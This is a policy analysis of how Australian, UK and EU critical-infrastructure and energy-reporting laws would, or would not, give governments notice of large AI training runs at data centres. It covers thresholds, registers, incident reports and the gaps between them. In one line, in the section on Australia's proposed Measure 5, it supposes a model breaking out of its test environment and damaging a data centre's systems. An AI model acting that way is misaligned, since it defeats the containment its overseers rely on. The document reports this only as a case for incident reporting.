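Australia's critical infrastructure register probably does not cover a data centre that works mainly for an AI developer. Under the current law, a data centre belongs on the register only if it mainly serves governments or the operators of other critical infrastructure. In July 2026, the Australian government proposed replacing this test with new ones, the most important of which depends on the size of the site. Most large commercial data centres would have to register under the proposal. But neither the current law nor the proposal requires operators to say what their computers are working on.

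### What goes on the register

Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* lists 22 classes of critical asset, including ports, hospitals, banks and electricity networks. Data centres and cloud services can qualify as "critical data storage or processing assets". The Secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, its most senior official, keeps the register and must not make it public.

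Each asset has a responsible entity, which for a data centre is normally the company that owns or runs it. This company reports the facility's location, the area it serves, the name, address and home country of every operator, the name and citizenship of its own chief executive, and the arrangements under which each operator runs its part. Direct interest holders must register too. These are people or companies that hold at least 10% of the asset, counting their associates' holdings, or a smaller interest that lets them influence or control it. They report what they hold, what influence it gives them, and who owns or controls them at each layer of ownership. Lenders whose only interest is security for a loan are exempt.

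Officials can learn a good deal from the register about who controls a data centre, but much less about who uses it. Good Ancestors points out that the data centre in its hypothetical cyberattack would not have to register information about the foreign renter, because the Act does not cover the site. But the renter would be missing from the register even if the Act did cover the site, because someone who rents computing time normally has no legal interest in the building or its computers.

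A large tenant might appear on the register. Any legal interest in an asset can count, and a lease usually creates one, so an AI developer that leased a whole building would probably have to register. The Act also defines an operator as anyone who operates the asset or part of it, which arguably includes a developer running its own servers in a colocation hall. These are inferences from the definitions. In either case the developer would not have to mention training, but an official who found its name listed against a 100 MW building would know whom to ask about it.

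The minister can make rules that expand the information the register collects, without a new Act of Parliament. So the government could probably already require registered data centres to report their IT load or how many AI chips they house. This would help only with sites that the existing Act covers.

### When the information arrives

A company must supply the first information within six months of its asset becoming critical or within 30 days of acquiring the duty to report, whichever is later. It then has 30 days to report any event that makes the information wrong or incomplete, such as gaining a new operator or a new 10% holder. It does not have to report a new customer that has no interest in the asset.

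A new data centre's six months to register probably begin when it opens, because the current test depends on the customers it serves. A developer could therefore start a four-month training run on opening day and finish it before the registration deadline.

The Secretary can share information from the register with others in government, including the ministers responsible for national security, defence, foreign investment and industry policy, and their departments, if it helps them do their work. Officials who assess AI risks may therefore find it easier to see register entries than foreign investment applications.

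### What the other duties would reveal

Registration is one of several duties under the Act, and ministerial rules determine which asset classes each duty applies to. The responsible entity may have to report a cyber security incident within 12 hours if it seriously disrupts essential services, or within 72 hours if it has a lesser effect on the asset, such as exposing data stored there. An incident involves unauthorised access, modification or impairment. A customer that trains a model on computers it has paid to use is authorised to use them, so the operator does not have to report the training. The theft of a model's weights would be an incident, but the government might first learn from the report that a valuable model was at the site, too late to help protect it.

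Risk management programmes are also unlikely to reveal a training run. The responsible entity must write a programme that identifies serious hazards to the asset and reduces them as far as is reasonably practicable. It keeps the programme and sends the government an annual report, due 90 days after the financial year ends. The report covers whether the programme was up to date and which hazards had a significant impact. Because the duty concerns threats to the data centre, such as a flood or a dishonest employee, the report would not necessarily mention a dangerous model that ran without interruption. Companies holding the government's strategic-level hosting certificate need no programme for the assets that provide the certified services, though they still file a shorter report.

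The Secretary's power to demand information is more promising. The Secretary can require a direct interest holder, the responsible entity or an operator to hand over information relevant to a function under the Act, such as assessing whether a critical asset poses a risk to national security. This would probably let the Secretary ask a registered data centre which customers use more than 10 MW, what chips they have installed and whether they have said they will train models. The maximum penalty for ignoring the demand is three times the penalty for failing to register. But officials must have reason to believe that the company holds the information, and they must think to ask. The power doesn't create a continuing duty to report each new run, and it doesn't extend to data centres outside the Act.

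The Act also allows something close to continuous monitoring. The minister can declare an especially important critical asset to be a "system of national significance". The operator may then have to send regular reports on the asset's computer systems to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, or install software that transmits the information automatically. Such data might show that a cluster had been running at full load for weeks, although the power is meant for cyber security. The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), the July consultation paper, proposes to repeal these reporting powers, which the department describes as unused and difficult to operate.

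### Section 12F, step by step

None of these duties matters for a data centre that the Act does not cover. Under section 12F, a data centre is a critical data storage or processing asset if it meets five conditions:

1. The company that owns or operates it sells data storage or processing as a commercial service.
2. The company uses it "wholly or primarily" to serve qualifying customers. These are federal, state and territory governments, bodies set up by their laws, and the responsible entities for other critical infrastructure, such as a major bank.
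3. The service relates to business critical data. This means personal information about at least 20,000 people, or certain information about a critical infrastructure asset, such as how to operate it.
4. The company knows that it is using the site in this way.
5. The site does not already belong to another class of critical asset, such as telecommunications.

The fourth condition depends partly on the customers. A bank that is responsible for critical infrastructure must take reasonable steps to tell its data centre provider when the service involves business critical data. If it doesn't, the provider may not know that the Act applies.

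A site that trains models for an AI developer will usually fail the second condition, because its customer is the developer, which is not a government and is not normally the responsible entity for critical infrastructure. A hospital might later depend on the finished model, but it would buy that service from the developer and have no relationship with the data centre that did the training. Even a site that runs the model for hospitals and banks could fail the condition if most of its work was for ordinary users.

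The customer test is the main obstacle, but Good Ancestors argues that the third condition is also a problem, because an AI data centre might hold only model weights, which are not business critical data. This argument is less convincing for training than for inference, because a training site also needs access to the training data, and a large collection of internet text almost certainly includes personal information about more than 20,000 people.

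That test can treat identical buildings differently. Suppose a landlord houses a training cluster for a cloud company, which also runs another Australian data centre for a state government. The cloud company is then the responsible entity for a critical asset, so it is a qualifying customer. On a literal reading, the landlord's building could be critical infrastructure if the training data contained enough personal information. An identical building next door, leased to a developer with no government business, would not be. The government would learn about only the first site, for reasons unrelated to the size of the training run.

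### The OpenAI and NEXTDC campus

Good Ancestors uses the planned 550 MW campus in Sydney as its main example. It puts the cost at A$7 billion and expects businesses and governments across the economy to use models trained there. Under the earlier assumptions for 8-bit training, the campus could perform about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if all 550 MW were IT load for GB300 chips. That is about nine times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

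Good Ancestors concludes that the Act would probably not cover the campus, because training a general-purpose model is not a service provided mainly to governments or critical infrastructure operators. That is the natural reading of section 12F if OpenAI takes most of the capacity. But NEXTDC has promoted the site as a source of computing power for government, finance and defence, and if those customers used most of the capacity, the Act could cover it. The Act also defines an asset broadly enough to include a single facility or computer system, so a hall reserved for government work might qualify even if the training hall beside it did not.

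At Epoch AI's average costs, the servers and networks for 550 MW would cost about US$14 billion, more than twice the announced A$7 billion. The announced figure must therefore exclude much of the computing equipment, which a company other than NEXTDC may end up owning. A register entry that described the campus and NEXTDC's shareholders could give little information about who owned the chips.

OpenAI and NEXTDC could volunteer to comply with the Act, as Good Ancestors acknowledges. The charity thinks they have an incentive to, because it would help them build trust. The government would then receive the information without any change to the law, but only as long as the companies chose to provide it.

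### What the minister could do now

The minister for home affairs has two ways to cover an AI data centre without amending the Act. One is to privately declare a particular asset to be critical infrastructure under section 51. The asset must relate to one of the Act's critical sectors, which include commercial data storage and processing. The minister must be satisfied that the asset is critical to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and there must be a risk to one of these if the public knew the asset was critical infrastructure.

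The company normally has 28 days to comment on a proposed declaration. If the minister then makes the declaration, it can apply the registration, risk management and incident reporting duties to the site. The register entry might still take six months, but the Secretary's power to demand information would apply immediately. This would be the fastest route under the Act for a government that had heard about a planned training run and wanted details.

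The secrecy condition makes section 51 a poor fit for the Sydney campus. Its developers have announced it and called it nation-building infrastructure, so it is hard to see how people knowing it was critical would cause harm. Section 51 might suit a less prominent site with a sensitive customer. Disclosing a declaration can be a crime, and the government's annual report to Parliament gives only the number of declarations, so the public would not know if the minister had already used the power on an AI data centre.

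Alternatively, the minister can add an asset, or a class of assets, through public rules. This route has no secrecy condition, but the minister must first consult the relevant state and territory governments. The minister could probably use it to add large data centres as a class. The main legal difficulty would be showing that they were critical to Australia. The Act is mostly about assets whose loss would seriously harm the country, and Australians might not notice if a cluster in Sydney stopped training a model for an American company. The danger would instead come from what the finished model could do.

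### Two proposals to cover training directly

In December 2025, two advocacy groups asked an independent review of the Act to close the gap. Good Ancestors recommended covering data centres that train or operate general-purpose models intended for wide use, regardless of their customers or the data they hold. It suggested adding a subsection to section 12F to define these sites by model size, compute used or the likely consequences of a failure. It also wanted a way to cover the models themselves, because a data centre operator cannot see or control every risk a model creates.

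The other submission, *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2025), came from Global Shield Australia, a non-profit that works to reduce global catastrophic risk. The submission made similar recommendations for sites that train or serve frontier models. It also proposed that risk management programmes cover hazards specific to AI, including a model that its operators cannot predict, monitor or constrain. Once the Act covered models, their providers would have to notify the government when someone used them to cause serious harm.

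Both groups argue mainly from Australia's dependence on AI. Global Shield Australia describes four stages, from AI as an optional tool to AI as essential as electricity, and places Australia between the second and third. Dependence is a good reason to cover the sites that run widely used models, since an outage there could quickly affect hospitals and banks. It is a weaker reason to cover training sites, because existing models can keep running elsewhere if a training cluster fails. The proposal on AI hazards is a better argument for covering training because it concerns harm that could come from the model itself. An operator that had to plan for losing control of a model would also need to find out whether anyone was training one on its computers.

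Under the groups' definition, which is based on training compute, only sites that trained large models would have to register, so the government could infer from a registration that such training was happening or planned. It could not infer this under a power threshold, because a site above the threshold would have to register whatever it was used for. But the compute test would be harder to apply, because an operator knows how much power its site can supply but may not know how much compute a customer's run will use.

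### What the Slay review concluded

Jill Slay conducted the independent review between November 2025 and January 2026, and the government tabled the report in Parliament on 24 March. According to the Department of Home Affairs, the review found that the Act had improved the visibility of critical assets but was too complex and poorly suited to new technologies. The review supported further work to consider possible gaps, including AI infrastructure and services, large-scale cloud computing and assets under construction. This was more cautious than the position of the two advocacy groups, which wanted the government to cover AI data centres outright.

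Assets under construction matter most for early notice, because registering them could alert the government to a large data centre a year or more before anyone trained a model there. None of the July paper's 21 measures deals specifically with such assets. Its proposed definition of a data centre refers to a facility that houses and operates computing equipment, so an unfinished building would probably not qualify.

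The review also found that many people in industry considered enforcement too weak, and it called boards' statements about their own compliance weak assurance. The register depends on companies recognising that the Act applies to them and reporting accurately. A clearer definition would help prevent honest mistakes, but a company that wanted to hide a cluster would report it only if it believed officials might find it.

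The government accepted all six of the review's recommendations in principle. It then proposed changes to the Act's structure and coverage in the July paper. Consultation on the paper closed on 31 July 2026.

### Four new routes to coverage

Measure 8 of the paper would replace the customer test in section 12F with four alternative routes. Most companies could then look at their own facilities, services or certificates to work out whether the Act applied to them. A company that qualified by several routes would have only one set of duties. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the proposed criteria.

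| Route | What would qualify | Site training models for an outside developer | Developer's own site, used only for its own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Shared or externally provided data centres, starting at 1 MW of rated IT load | Yes, above the threshold | Probably not |
| Service | Cloud, hosting and similar providers with a large enough Australian business | Possibly | Probably not |
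| Certification | Providers certified to host sensitive government information | Only with a certificate | Only with a certificate |
| Ministerial designation | Exceptional cases where the government depends on a supplier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The facility route would make the biggest difference to AI. It would almost certainly cover the Sydney campus if NEXTDC provided the site to OpenAI and other customers. It would probably also require many more foreign companies to seek approval before starting a data centre, because foreign investment review uses the Act's definition.

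The service route looks like a less reliable way to cover training. The department suggests measuring a provider's size by its Australian revenue, customer numbers, data volume or staff. A company that rented 50 MW of chips in Sydney to an American developer might have no other customers, a handful of local employees and little revenue from Australia. The facility route would cover the building, but the registered company might be the landlord, which knows less about the computers than the cloud provider does.

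### Is 1 MW low enough?

The department drew the 1 MW starting point partly from the United Kingdom's proposed rules for third-party data centres, and has asked whether it suits the Australian market. This threshold is low enough that a developer could not complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP at a single site below it without much better chips or much more time. Even on the most favourable figures for Vera Rubin chips, nine months of training at a 1 MW site would provide only about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

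But the 1 MW threshold may rise. The department notes that it could draw in small providers and new entrants, and that commercial data centres typically range from about 15 MW to well over 100 MW. If the threshold rose to 15 MW, a site just below it could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with GB300 chips, or 3.6 × 10^26 with Vera Rubin chips, which is about 70% of the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

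The department has also asked how to measure rated IT load, with options including design, installed, contracted and operating capacity. Design capacity would be best for early notice, as it shows how large the finished site could become. Installed capacity would be a better guide to what a customer could train there today, so a register could usefully record both.

Several buildings could count as one data centre if they worked as a single unit, with common operation, shared infrastructure and integrated security. Being close together or having the same owner would not be enough. With a 1 MW threshold, this grouping rule would rarely decide whether a large AI site had to register, because each building would pass it alone. The rule would matter more if the threshold rose, or if officials used the register to estimate how much training a campus could support. Grouping buildings this way would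 not reveal that a developer was spreading one training run across separate campuses.

### A developer's own cluster

The facility route may not cover some frontier training. The department says the route is aimed at shared, colocation or "otherwise externally provided" facilities, rather than internal systems that an owner uses only for its own purposes. A developer that owned both the building and the chips, and trained only its own models there, could argue that it had no duty to register. The paper does not discuss such a site, so this is an inference from the wording.

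The other routes would not clearly fill the gap. A developer that trains its own model is not providing a commercial service to someone else, so the service route would not apply unless it also serves customers. A developer that held no government data would not need a government hosting certificate. The reserve power for ministers applies to companies that supply the government. The current power to make private declarations might not help either, because the asset must relate to a critical sector and the data sector consists of companies that provide services.

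The department probably did not intend to exclude large AI training sites. It describes the excluded systems as internal enterprise systems, and separately says it does not want to cover ordinary office server rooms. A 500 MW training campus is neither ordinary nor incidental to its owner's business. Many developers would also use a large site to answer customers' questions, so they could not claim it served only their own purposes. The exclusion therefore most clearly applies to a site that only trains and tests its owner's models.

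A data centre could gain or lose its exemption even if its chips, building and owner stayed the same. If one of xAI's Colossus sites had been in Australia, it might have been exempt while xAI used it only for its own work. Renting part of it to Anthropic would have made it a shared facility, and it might have become exempt again if that arrangement ended.

The government could close the gap by setting a separate threshold for data centres used only by their owners. According to the earlier calculations, a 4 MW threshold would exclude ordinary server rooms but cover any site that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The standards the government is considering for AI infrastructure might also apply to developers that own such sites, but would not put the sites on this register.

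### What a new register could ask

Measure 2 of the paper would change how the government decides what information goes on the register. The Act would list broad categories of information, and rules would set the exact items, which could differ between types of asset. The department wants one category to cover the key systems, suppliers and dependencies that an asset needs to keep working. The rules for data centres could reasonably include IT load and chip suppliers in that category. Customers fit less well, because a data centre can usually keep running if one leaves.

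The current Act already lets rules add any further item to the register, so the flexibility is less new than it appears. If Parliament replaced that open-ended power with a closed list of categories, the government might find it harder to ask about AI. The register could then include a question about training only if Parliament worded the categories broadly enough to cover it.

The proposed rules on changes look more useful. They would name the kinds of change that a company must report and could set a different deadline for each. One such change could be gaining a customer that takes more than 10 MW. An investment condition could require the same report, but a rule would bind Australian owners as well as foreign ones. The department says it would collect information only where justified, so it would need to explain why a large customer's identity mattered to the infrastructure's security.

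A related proposal, Measure 17, would require some companies with practical control over an asset to register as "relevant operators". The department has in mind outsourced contractors and equipment makers, but a developer that ran its own cluster inside someone else's data centre might also qualify. The developer would then have a direct duty to cooperate with the responsible entity and notify it of certain matters. Registration could also give the government a named contact at the developer, which would know about the training.

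Measure 5 would clarify that a cyber security incident can involve AI. It may currently be unclear whether an incident is "unauthorised" when an AI system with permission to operate causes the harm. The change would cover cyber-related harm to a critical asset caused by an AI system that was compromised, manipulated or "materially uncontrolled". An operator might therefore have to report a model that broke out of its test environment and damaged the data centre's systems. Neither ordinary model errors nor a training run that went as planned would trigger a report, and the department says it does not intend to create a general reporting scheme for AI incidents.

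To implement the proposals, Parliament would have to amend the Act, and the government would then consult again on the detailed rules, including the final threshold and exclusions. Newly covered data centres would also get a transition period before their duties began.

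## What do UK and EU data centre rules tell governments about computing power?

Australia's 1 MW proposal borrows from a British bill that would require operators of large data centres to register with Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Operators would have to give their names, but not the size or location of their data centres. The European Union's cybersecurity registry omits much the same information. A separate EU energy database records the power of the computing equipment installed at each site, which makes it the best official guide to where in Europe a large training run could happen. But its figures arrive once a year, months late, and most operators required to report in the first round did not.

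### Critical national infrastructure without duties

In September 2024, the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the status it gives to energy and water systems. DSIT (2024), the government's technology department, announced that the designation covered both the buildings and the cloud operators that use them, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to Electrical Review's *Data centres join power grid in gaining Critical National Infrastructure designation* (2024), the industry would get a dedicated government team, priority access to the security services, and coordinated help in an emergency such as a cyberattack or extreme weather.

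The designation offered support but created no legal duties, so data centre operators did not have to register, state their capacity or name their customers. According to the government's factsheet *Data centres* (2026), there were still no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience 18 months after the designation. The dedicated team may hear about planned AI sites, but it learns only what the companies choose to tell it.

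UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would turn this support into regulation by adding data centres to the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which already cover energy, transport, health and some digital services. UK Parliament's record of the Bill's progress shows that the Commons passed it in June 2026 and a Lords committee examined it in September. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would return to the Bill on 7 December. As of early December 2026, the Bill is close to becoming law. Once it does, ministers will still have to make further regulations to bring the data centre duties into force.

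### Which sites the Bill covers

The Bill sets its thresholds by rated IT load. A data centre that serves other organisations qualifies at 1 MW. A site run "on an enterprise basis", meaning solely to provide IT services for the business that owns or manages it, qualifies at 10 MW. The operator's nationality and the customers' line of work do not affect whether a site qualifies.

The Australian proposal might leave out a developer that trains only its own models on its own site. Britain's second threshold would require that developer to register once the site reached 10 MW. On the earlier assumptions for 8-bit training, a site just below 10 MW could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days with GB300 chips, or 2.4 × 10^26 with Vera Rubin chips, which is about half the estimated training compute of Grok 4. So an exempt site can already do enough training to matter, and it will be able to do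 more as chips improve unless ministers lower the threshold, which the government says they will be able to do.

The thresholds were designed with outages in mind, not AI training. In a February 2026 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister told a Commons committee that they should cover the data centres whose disruption could do the most harm, while sparing smaller operators. It is therefore partly luck that the 1 MW threshold is also low enough to be useful for monitoring training runs.

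Two definitions could make it unclear whether a data centre near the threshold is covered. The Bill defines rated IT load as the maximum power available to run the computers in the data centre, whereas the government's factsheet describes it as the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation. If a developer builds its own hall with a 12 MW supply and starts with 3 MW of computers, the hall is probably over the threshold under the Bill's definition and well under it under the factsheet's. The Bill's definition is better for early notice because it reflects what the hall could soon hold. The Bill also lets a "data centre" be part of a building or a group of buildings, without explaining when separate buildings form a group. A developer with two 8 MW buildings on one campus could argue that they are separate data centres, each under the threshold.

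The Bill also applies to data centres run by or for the government, with exceptions for the intelligence agencies and for commercial services that handle the government's secret or top secret material. Ministers are unlikely to miss much because of these exceptions, since they can ask their own agencies.

### An entry on Ofcom's list

An operator that meets a threshold would have three months to give Ofcom its name, address, contact details and the names of its directors or partners, and seven days to report any change to these details. For a company, the address is its registered or principal office, which may be far from the computers. The required information does not include the site's location, its rated IT load, the number of sites, the owner of the chips or the customers. It also leaves out shareholders, so the entry would contain less information about who controls the operator than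 an entry on Australia's register.

The proposed British list would therefore show more about who the operators are than about what facilities they have. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026), the minister said in committee that the information would let regulators monitor the sector properly. It would tell Ofcom whom to contact, but an operator already on the list would probably have nothing new to enter when it opened a 200 MW building, since its name, office and directors would be the same.

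The list could also be short. According to the government's factsheet, ten operators run two-thirds of the UK's live capacity. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), in *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing, estimate total capacity at about 2 GW. On those figures, ten entries might cover roughly 1.3 GW of capacity without showing which company had 20 MW and which had 300 MW.

The three-month registration deadline is half of Australia's six months, but a developer that started training at a new operator's first site on opening day could still be about 90 days into its training run before the operator had to register.

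### Incident reports and the customers they reveal

Operators would have to notify Ofcom within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, would also get both. The initial notice would identify the organisation, the affected service and the incident. The fuller report would describe the incident's nature, consequences and likely impact, as far as the operator knew them. For data centres, the duty would also cover incidents that could have had a significant impact but did not. Baroness Neville-Jones, a member of the Lords, proposed removing these near misses from the duty, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

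A power failure that stopped a training run might count as an incident, because the rules cover the continuity of a data centre's service as well as the security of its systems. Ofcom could learn from a report about a failed electrical transformer that one AI developer was using a whole building. But a training run that goes to plan is not an incident, so a government would hear only about the runs that went wrong and couldn't rely on these reports for planning.

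Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes a further duty, to alert customers who may be affected by a significant incident. To do this, an operator needs an up-to-date list of its customers and some idea of what each depends on. The Bill does not require the operator to give Ofcom this list, but the duty would make it harder for the operator to tell an inspector that it didn't know who was using its data centre.

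### What Ofcom and ministers could ask for

Ofcom's powers go well beyond the list. It could demand information from operators, inspect sites, interview staff and fine companies that did not comply. These powers are for checking whether operators are meeting their obligations on the security and continuity of the service. Asking how much power a site's largest customer uses seems easy to justify, since losing that customer's cluster would be a serious incident. Ofcom would find it harder to justify asking whether the customer was about to train a model with dangerous abilities.

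Part 4 of the Bill fits that question better. It would let ministers give directions to regulated companies and to regulators when a threat to their network and information systems puts national security at risk. It also has its own provisions for gathering information and inspecting premises. A minister who had reason to fear that a foreign intelligence service was trying to steal a model's weights from a British site could probably use these powers to find out what was there. Officials would need a reason to ask before they learned anything, as they do with the Australian power to demand information.

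Regulations could require operators to supply this information routinely. The government says it may add to the categories of information operators must supply, and that it may develop specific requirements for data centres through consultation. Rated IT load is the obvious first addition, because every operator already has to work it out to know whether the law applies. Site addresses would be very easy to add. A requirement to report any customer taking more than 10 MW would be more contentious, but would fit a regime meant to show how far the country depends on particular buildings. None of these additions would need another Act if the power to add categories is as broad as the government describes.

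Ministers may also get some powers over the developers themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October 2026, AI minister Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the Bill could better protect essential services from emerging threats. A new government clause followed, which Smith (2026), in the critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. A developer could fall within the law as one of the Bill's "critical suppliers" if a power company or data centre relied on its model. A developer training its first model would not be covered, because it would supply nobody, but one whose current model was widely used might have to answer questions about its next.

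Britain's planning and energy policies offer earlier notice than any of this. Clark and colleagues describe five AI Growth Zones, which can support data centres of more than 500 MW, and a voluntary Data Centre Covenant that the government published in October 2026. "Strategic" projects that meet the covenant's tests, such as those on environmental standards and skills, can get help connecting to the grid faster. Developers want grid connections badly enough that the government could require them, as a condition of its help, to say who will use the computers and whether those users will train models.

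### The cloud register

The UK already requires larger cloud providers to register with the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. The Bill would add each company's directors and the kinds of digital service it provides to the register, and would set the same three-month and seven-day deadlines. The regulator, renamed the Information Commission, would send GCHQ a copy of the register within four months of the change and every year after that. GCHQ would then have a list of cloud companies, but not of their clusters or customers.

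Some companies that rent out AI chips might not count as cloud providers under the Bill. To count, a company must offer a shareable pool of computing that customers can obtain on demand and by self-service, and that can expand and shrink automatically. A company that rents out chips by the hour clearly fits. One that builds a 50 MW cluster and leases all of it to a single developer for five years fits less well, because that arrangement is neither self-service nor elastic. Large training runs are more likely to use the second kind of contract.

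### The EU's security registry

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, covers cloud and data centre providers that are at least medium-sized companies, which roughly means 50 or more staff, or turnover and assets both above €10 million. It has no megawatt threshold, so a new landlord with a large building, few staff and no revenue could be too small to be covered, although the size calculation normally includes the wider corporate group.

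Cloud companies, data centre companies and several other kinds of digital provider register with a national authority, which passes most of the information to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA keeps a registry of these companies, and national authorities can ask for access to it. Each entry lists the company's name, type, main and other EU offices, contact details and the countries where it provides services. Companies also report the ranges of internet addresses they use, but those stay with the national authority.

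NIS2 generally places cloud and data centre companies under the jurisdiction of the country where they have their main establishment, usually where they take their main decisions about cyber security. The registry is therefore a poor guide to where computing power is and who uses it. Suppose an Irish company owns a 40 MW data centre in Spain and leases it to a Dutch cloud company, which rents the chips to a French AI developer. The Irish company registers in Ireland and the cloud company in the Netherlands. Spain appears only as a country where they provide services. The developer does not appear, even though with GB300 chips it could perform about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP there in 100 days.

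A developer that owned its data centre would be even harder to find, because the directive's introductory text says that "data centre service" should not apply to in-house data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. The UK rules would cover the same site if its capacity were 10 MW or more.

Incident reports under NIS2 follow a timetable similar to the British one, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. Like the British and Australian reports, they would not cover an ordinary training run. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point where companies could file these reports and those required by several other EU laws. In January 2026, it proposed further amendments to make NIS2 easier to comply with. Both proposals are mainly meant to reduce paperwork.

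### Critical entities

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, also from 2022, covers physical threats such as sabotage and floods. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the companies whose failure would significantly disrupt essential services, which can include data centre and cloud providers. They weigh how many people use a service, which other sectors depend on it, the company's market share and whether there are alternatives.

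An AI training site is a weak candidate on all of those criteria, since existing models would keep running if it failed. Even if a country selected its operator, the directive exempts digital infrastructure companies from most of its duties because NIS2 already regulates them. Selection would mainly subject the operator to the stricter supervision that NIS2 reserves for essential entities. The Commission receives the number of critical entities in each sector and the thresholds that countries applied, but not a description of each company's computers.

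### The energy database

The EU's most useful record of computing capacity comes from climate policy. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report on each site every year. The first reports were due in September 2024, and reports since then have been due by 15 May, covering the previous calendar year. The law covers colocation sites, cloud sites and companies' own data centres. The main exemption is for sites that serve only defence or civil protection.

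Each report identifies the data centre, its owner and operator, the municipality, the type of site and the date it began operating. It also gives the installed IT power, the floor area, the energy used by the whole site and by its computers alone, and figures for water, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. In the Spanish example, only this report would show that a particular town has a 40 MW site.

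The public sees much less, because the Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the EU, and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The directive separately requires operators to publish some of the same information themselves, but lets them withhold trade secrets and other confidential material. Officials who work on AI security can see the figures for individual sites if they can get access to a database that energy departments run.

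The first round of reporting also provides rare evidence of how complete such registers are. The Commission's first technical report on the database, published in 2025, found that only a little over a third of the data centres it expected to report had done so, with wide differences between countries. Some of the shortfall was probably temporary, because the detailed rules had appeared only months before the first deadline and some countries were slow to set up their own systems. Countries were also slow to implement NIS2. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully done so. Officials using either register in its first year could not have safely assumed that a missing site did not exist.

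The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could give governments information earlier in a project. The Commission announced the plan in April 2025 as part of an effort to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by simplifying permits for projects that use energy and water efficiently. An applicant for a faster permit could state its planned IT load and intended use before construction began. However, the Commission's announced aims were to build capacity and did not include monitoring how it is used.

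### The fields side by side

| Duty | Information | Timing | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK data centre list (Bill) | Operator's name, office address, directors or partners, contact details | Within 3 months; changes within 7 days | Ofcom | No duty to publish |
| UK cloud register (as the Bill would amend it) | The same, plus the kinds of digital service provided | Within 3 months; changes within 7 days | Information Commission, with a yearly copy to GCHQ | No duty to publish |
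| UK incident reports (Bill) | Organisation, service and incident; then nature, consequences and likely impact | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Ofcom for data centres, Information Commission for cloud; also the National Cyber Security Centre | No, but affected customers receive a warning |
| NIS2 registry | Name, sector and type, EU offices or representative, contact details, countries served, internet address ranges | On registration; changes within 3 months | National authority, then ENISA, without the address ranges | No |
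| NIS2 incident reports | Suspected malice and cross-border effects; then severity and impact; then cause and remedies | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | National authority or response team | Not normally |
| Critical entities list | Identity of each entity; the Commission gets numbers, services and thresholds | Review at least every four years | National authority and Commission | No |
| EU energy database | Site name, owner, operator, municipality, type, start date and backup arrangements; installed IT power, floor area, energy, batteries, cooling, water, waste heat and renewables; server and storage capacity; data traffic | Yearly, by 15 May | EU database, directly or through a national scheme | National and EU totals |

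### Reading the energy figures for signs of training

An analyst with access to individual energy reports could combine several fields in the table to pick out the sites worth asking about, even though no field mentions AI.

With the conversion from megawatts to FLOP, a site's installed IT power gives an upper limit on the training it could have done. A site at the 500 kW reporting threshold could do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days with GB300 chips, so any single site capable of a frontier run should be in the database. Power per square metre of computer room helps to distinguish AI hardware from ordinary servers, because a rack of 72 GB300 chips uses about 150 kW, many times as much as a typical server rack. The database also records server capacity, but that figure relies on an efficiency test designed for general-purpose processors, so it is unlikely to convert neatly into FLOP.

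Energy use shows how heavily the computers were used. A 40 MW site running at full power for a year would use about 350 gigawatt-hours. If its computers used 300 gigawatt-hours, they were busy most of the time. Data traffic is another clue because training moves enormous amounts of data between chips inside the building but relatively little in and out of it. A dense, busy site with little external traffic looks more like a training cluster than a video service or a web host.

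A site that uses a lot of energy but generates little traffic could be a scientific supercomputer or a cluster answering text questions, rather than a training cluster. Annual totals also cannot distinguish one four-month training run from a year of small experiments. An analyst would therefore have a shortlist of sites but could not tell which had trained a frontier model.

The reporting delay is a bigger problem than the ambiguity. If a developer had trained a model in Europe on the same schedule as GPT-6 Astra and released it in September 2026, the operator's energy report for that year would be due in May 2027, eight months after the release. An earlier report might have shown that the site existed, but a new site would not have one.

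### Capacity or customers?

Whether a data centre is covered by the British Bill depends on its electrical capacity, while coverage under the EU's critical entities rules and Australia's current law depends mainly on who relies on it. Capacity is the better test for finding possible training runs, because an operator knows it before signing any customers and it does not change when a tenant leaves.

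Electrical capacity is a worse test of a data centre's importance to the public than of its computing power. The UK government's factsheet supports the case for regulation with an incident from July 2022, when two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave and took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. If the trust ran those data centres purely for itself, the Bill's threshold would be 10 MW, which a hospital's own computer rooms are very unlikely to reach. In August 2026, Baroness Kidron, another member of the Lords, proposed an amendment that would address such cases by letting Ofcom cover a data centre of any size if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life, taking account of its customers and its links to essential services. Adding this test to the megawatt thresholds would not reduce their coverage of data centres used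 for training, but replacing the thresholds with it would recreate the gap in Australia's law.

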